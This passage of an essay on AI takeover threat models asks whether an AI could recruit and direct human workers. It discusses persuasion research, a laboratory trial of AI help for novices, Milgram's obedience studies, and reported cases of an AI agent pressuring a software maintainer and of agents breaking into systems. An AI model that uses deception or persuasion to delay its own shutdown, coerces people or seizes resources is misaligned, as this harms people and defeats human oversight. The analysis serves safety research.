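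Giving away part of a bonus takes a moment and costs at most £1, while keeping a cooling system running means turning up for months, often at inconvenient hours, and doing the work well when nobody is checking. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect any difference in donations between those who had talked to the AI and those who had not. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again after 5 to 10 months.

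That decay matters less if the AI can talk to its workers every day, which would take it very little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. A wage also gives workers a continuing reason to turn up, without any conversation. So persuasion may be especially useful when a single decision is enough, such as signing a lease or taking a job. It may be even more useful for preventing interference. If an AI persuades an official to wait another week before deciding whether to shut down a data centre, it gains that week even if her opinion doesn't stay changed for ten months.

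The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. This would help a dishonest AI. But the experiments covered only typed conversations between strangers who had chosen to take part in a survey. A caller can't deliver 294 words to a technician in under a second, and the technician has colleagues she trusts more than a stranger on the phone.

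### Guiding unskilled hands

Willing workers may not know how to do the job. Cotra's scenario of unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces works only if AI can make up for their lack of skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and tried to carry out a series of demanding laboratory procedures. They were taught only safety and, in a short course, how to use AI. Half had the ordinary internet, and the other half also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

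With AI help, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone. The difference is well within what chance would produce, and so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, they estimate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

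The more detailed results look somewhat better for the AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

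Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn a delicate task better by watching someone do it than by reading about it. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so the AI could not see what they were doing. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, an error that a novice would struggle to notice. Participants with the AI lost some faith in it between the second week and the eighth, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

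The trial differs greatly from the earpiece scenario because the participants decided what to do and when to ask the AI for help, instead of following its directions. An AI directing the work through a camera would also notice mistakes that the worker had missed. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The negative result is therefore weak evidence that this stronger form of help would fail, but it is a good reason not to assume that knowing how to do a job is enough to talk somebody else through it.

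The attendance records suggest better prospects for an AI employer. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and could leave without penalty. They came to 37 of the 39 sessions on average, though most of them failed at the core sequence. Ordinary payment kept a group of mostly undergraduates at frustrating work for eight weeks, which is much stronger evidence about sustained labour than a donation of a few pence.

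Outside the laboratory, software has directed physical work for decades. In many warehouses, a headset tells workers which shelf to go to, and they read back a number printed there to confirm the location. Ride-hailing apps assign jobs to millions of drivers, set the fare and suggest the route. These systems show that large numbers of people will take moment-to-moment instructions from a program if they are paid. They work partly because engineers simplified the tasks in advance by numbering every shelf and mapping every road, and nobody has done similar preparation for work inside a failing substation.

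Such workers can still act together. In 2019 a Washington television station reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps at the same moment so that the software would register a shortage and raise the fare. They could do this without a union because they were all in the same car park, and they had to refuse work for only a few minutes because the software reacted that quickly.

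### Workers who know whom they serve

In nearly all these trials, people had good reason to think the work was legitimate. The staff at Andon Market sold books and candles, the donors gave to a well-known charity, and an ethics board had approved the laboratory study. Everyone was free to leave, and nobody was serving a hostile aim.

These conditions are roughly what an AI's recruits would face if it hid what it was doing, because they too would believe that the work was ordinary. The trials therefore apply to the early part of a takeover, when the AI relies on payment and deception. They provide very little evidence about what happens after people find out. A technician who learns that an AI has stolen the machines she services has to think about the law, her neighbours and whether she will be replaced, and she may then be less willing to work for $25. In the earlier example, the AI needed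 only 1% of the people with the right skills to stay, and nobody has measured whether 1% would.

Whether an AI could force people to work would be hard to measure, because researchers have to obtain consent and let people leave. The nearest evidence is probably Stanley Milgram's work at Yale in the early 1960s. In his best-known experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers went on giving a stranger what they took to be severe electric shocks because a researcher in the room told them to continue. They could have walked out and kept their payment. When the researcher gave the same orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed to the end, and some only pretended to obey. Critics argue that many of the volunteers doubted that the shocks were real. If the telephone result holds for AI, a system that could only speak to its workers from a distance would find it harder to keep them doing work they thought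 was wrong, unless it could see what they were doing.

There is less evidence on threats. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused. One refusal is weak evidence about whether such threats work, since governments threatening war got everything they demanded only about four times in ten. Agents did better that year when they needed nobody's consent. In several incidents they broke into computer systems and took digital resources without human help.
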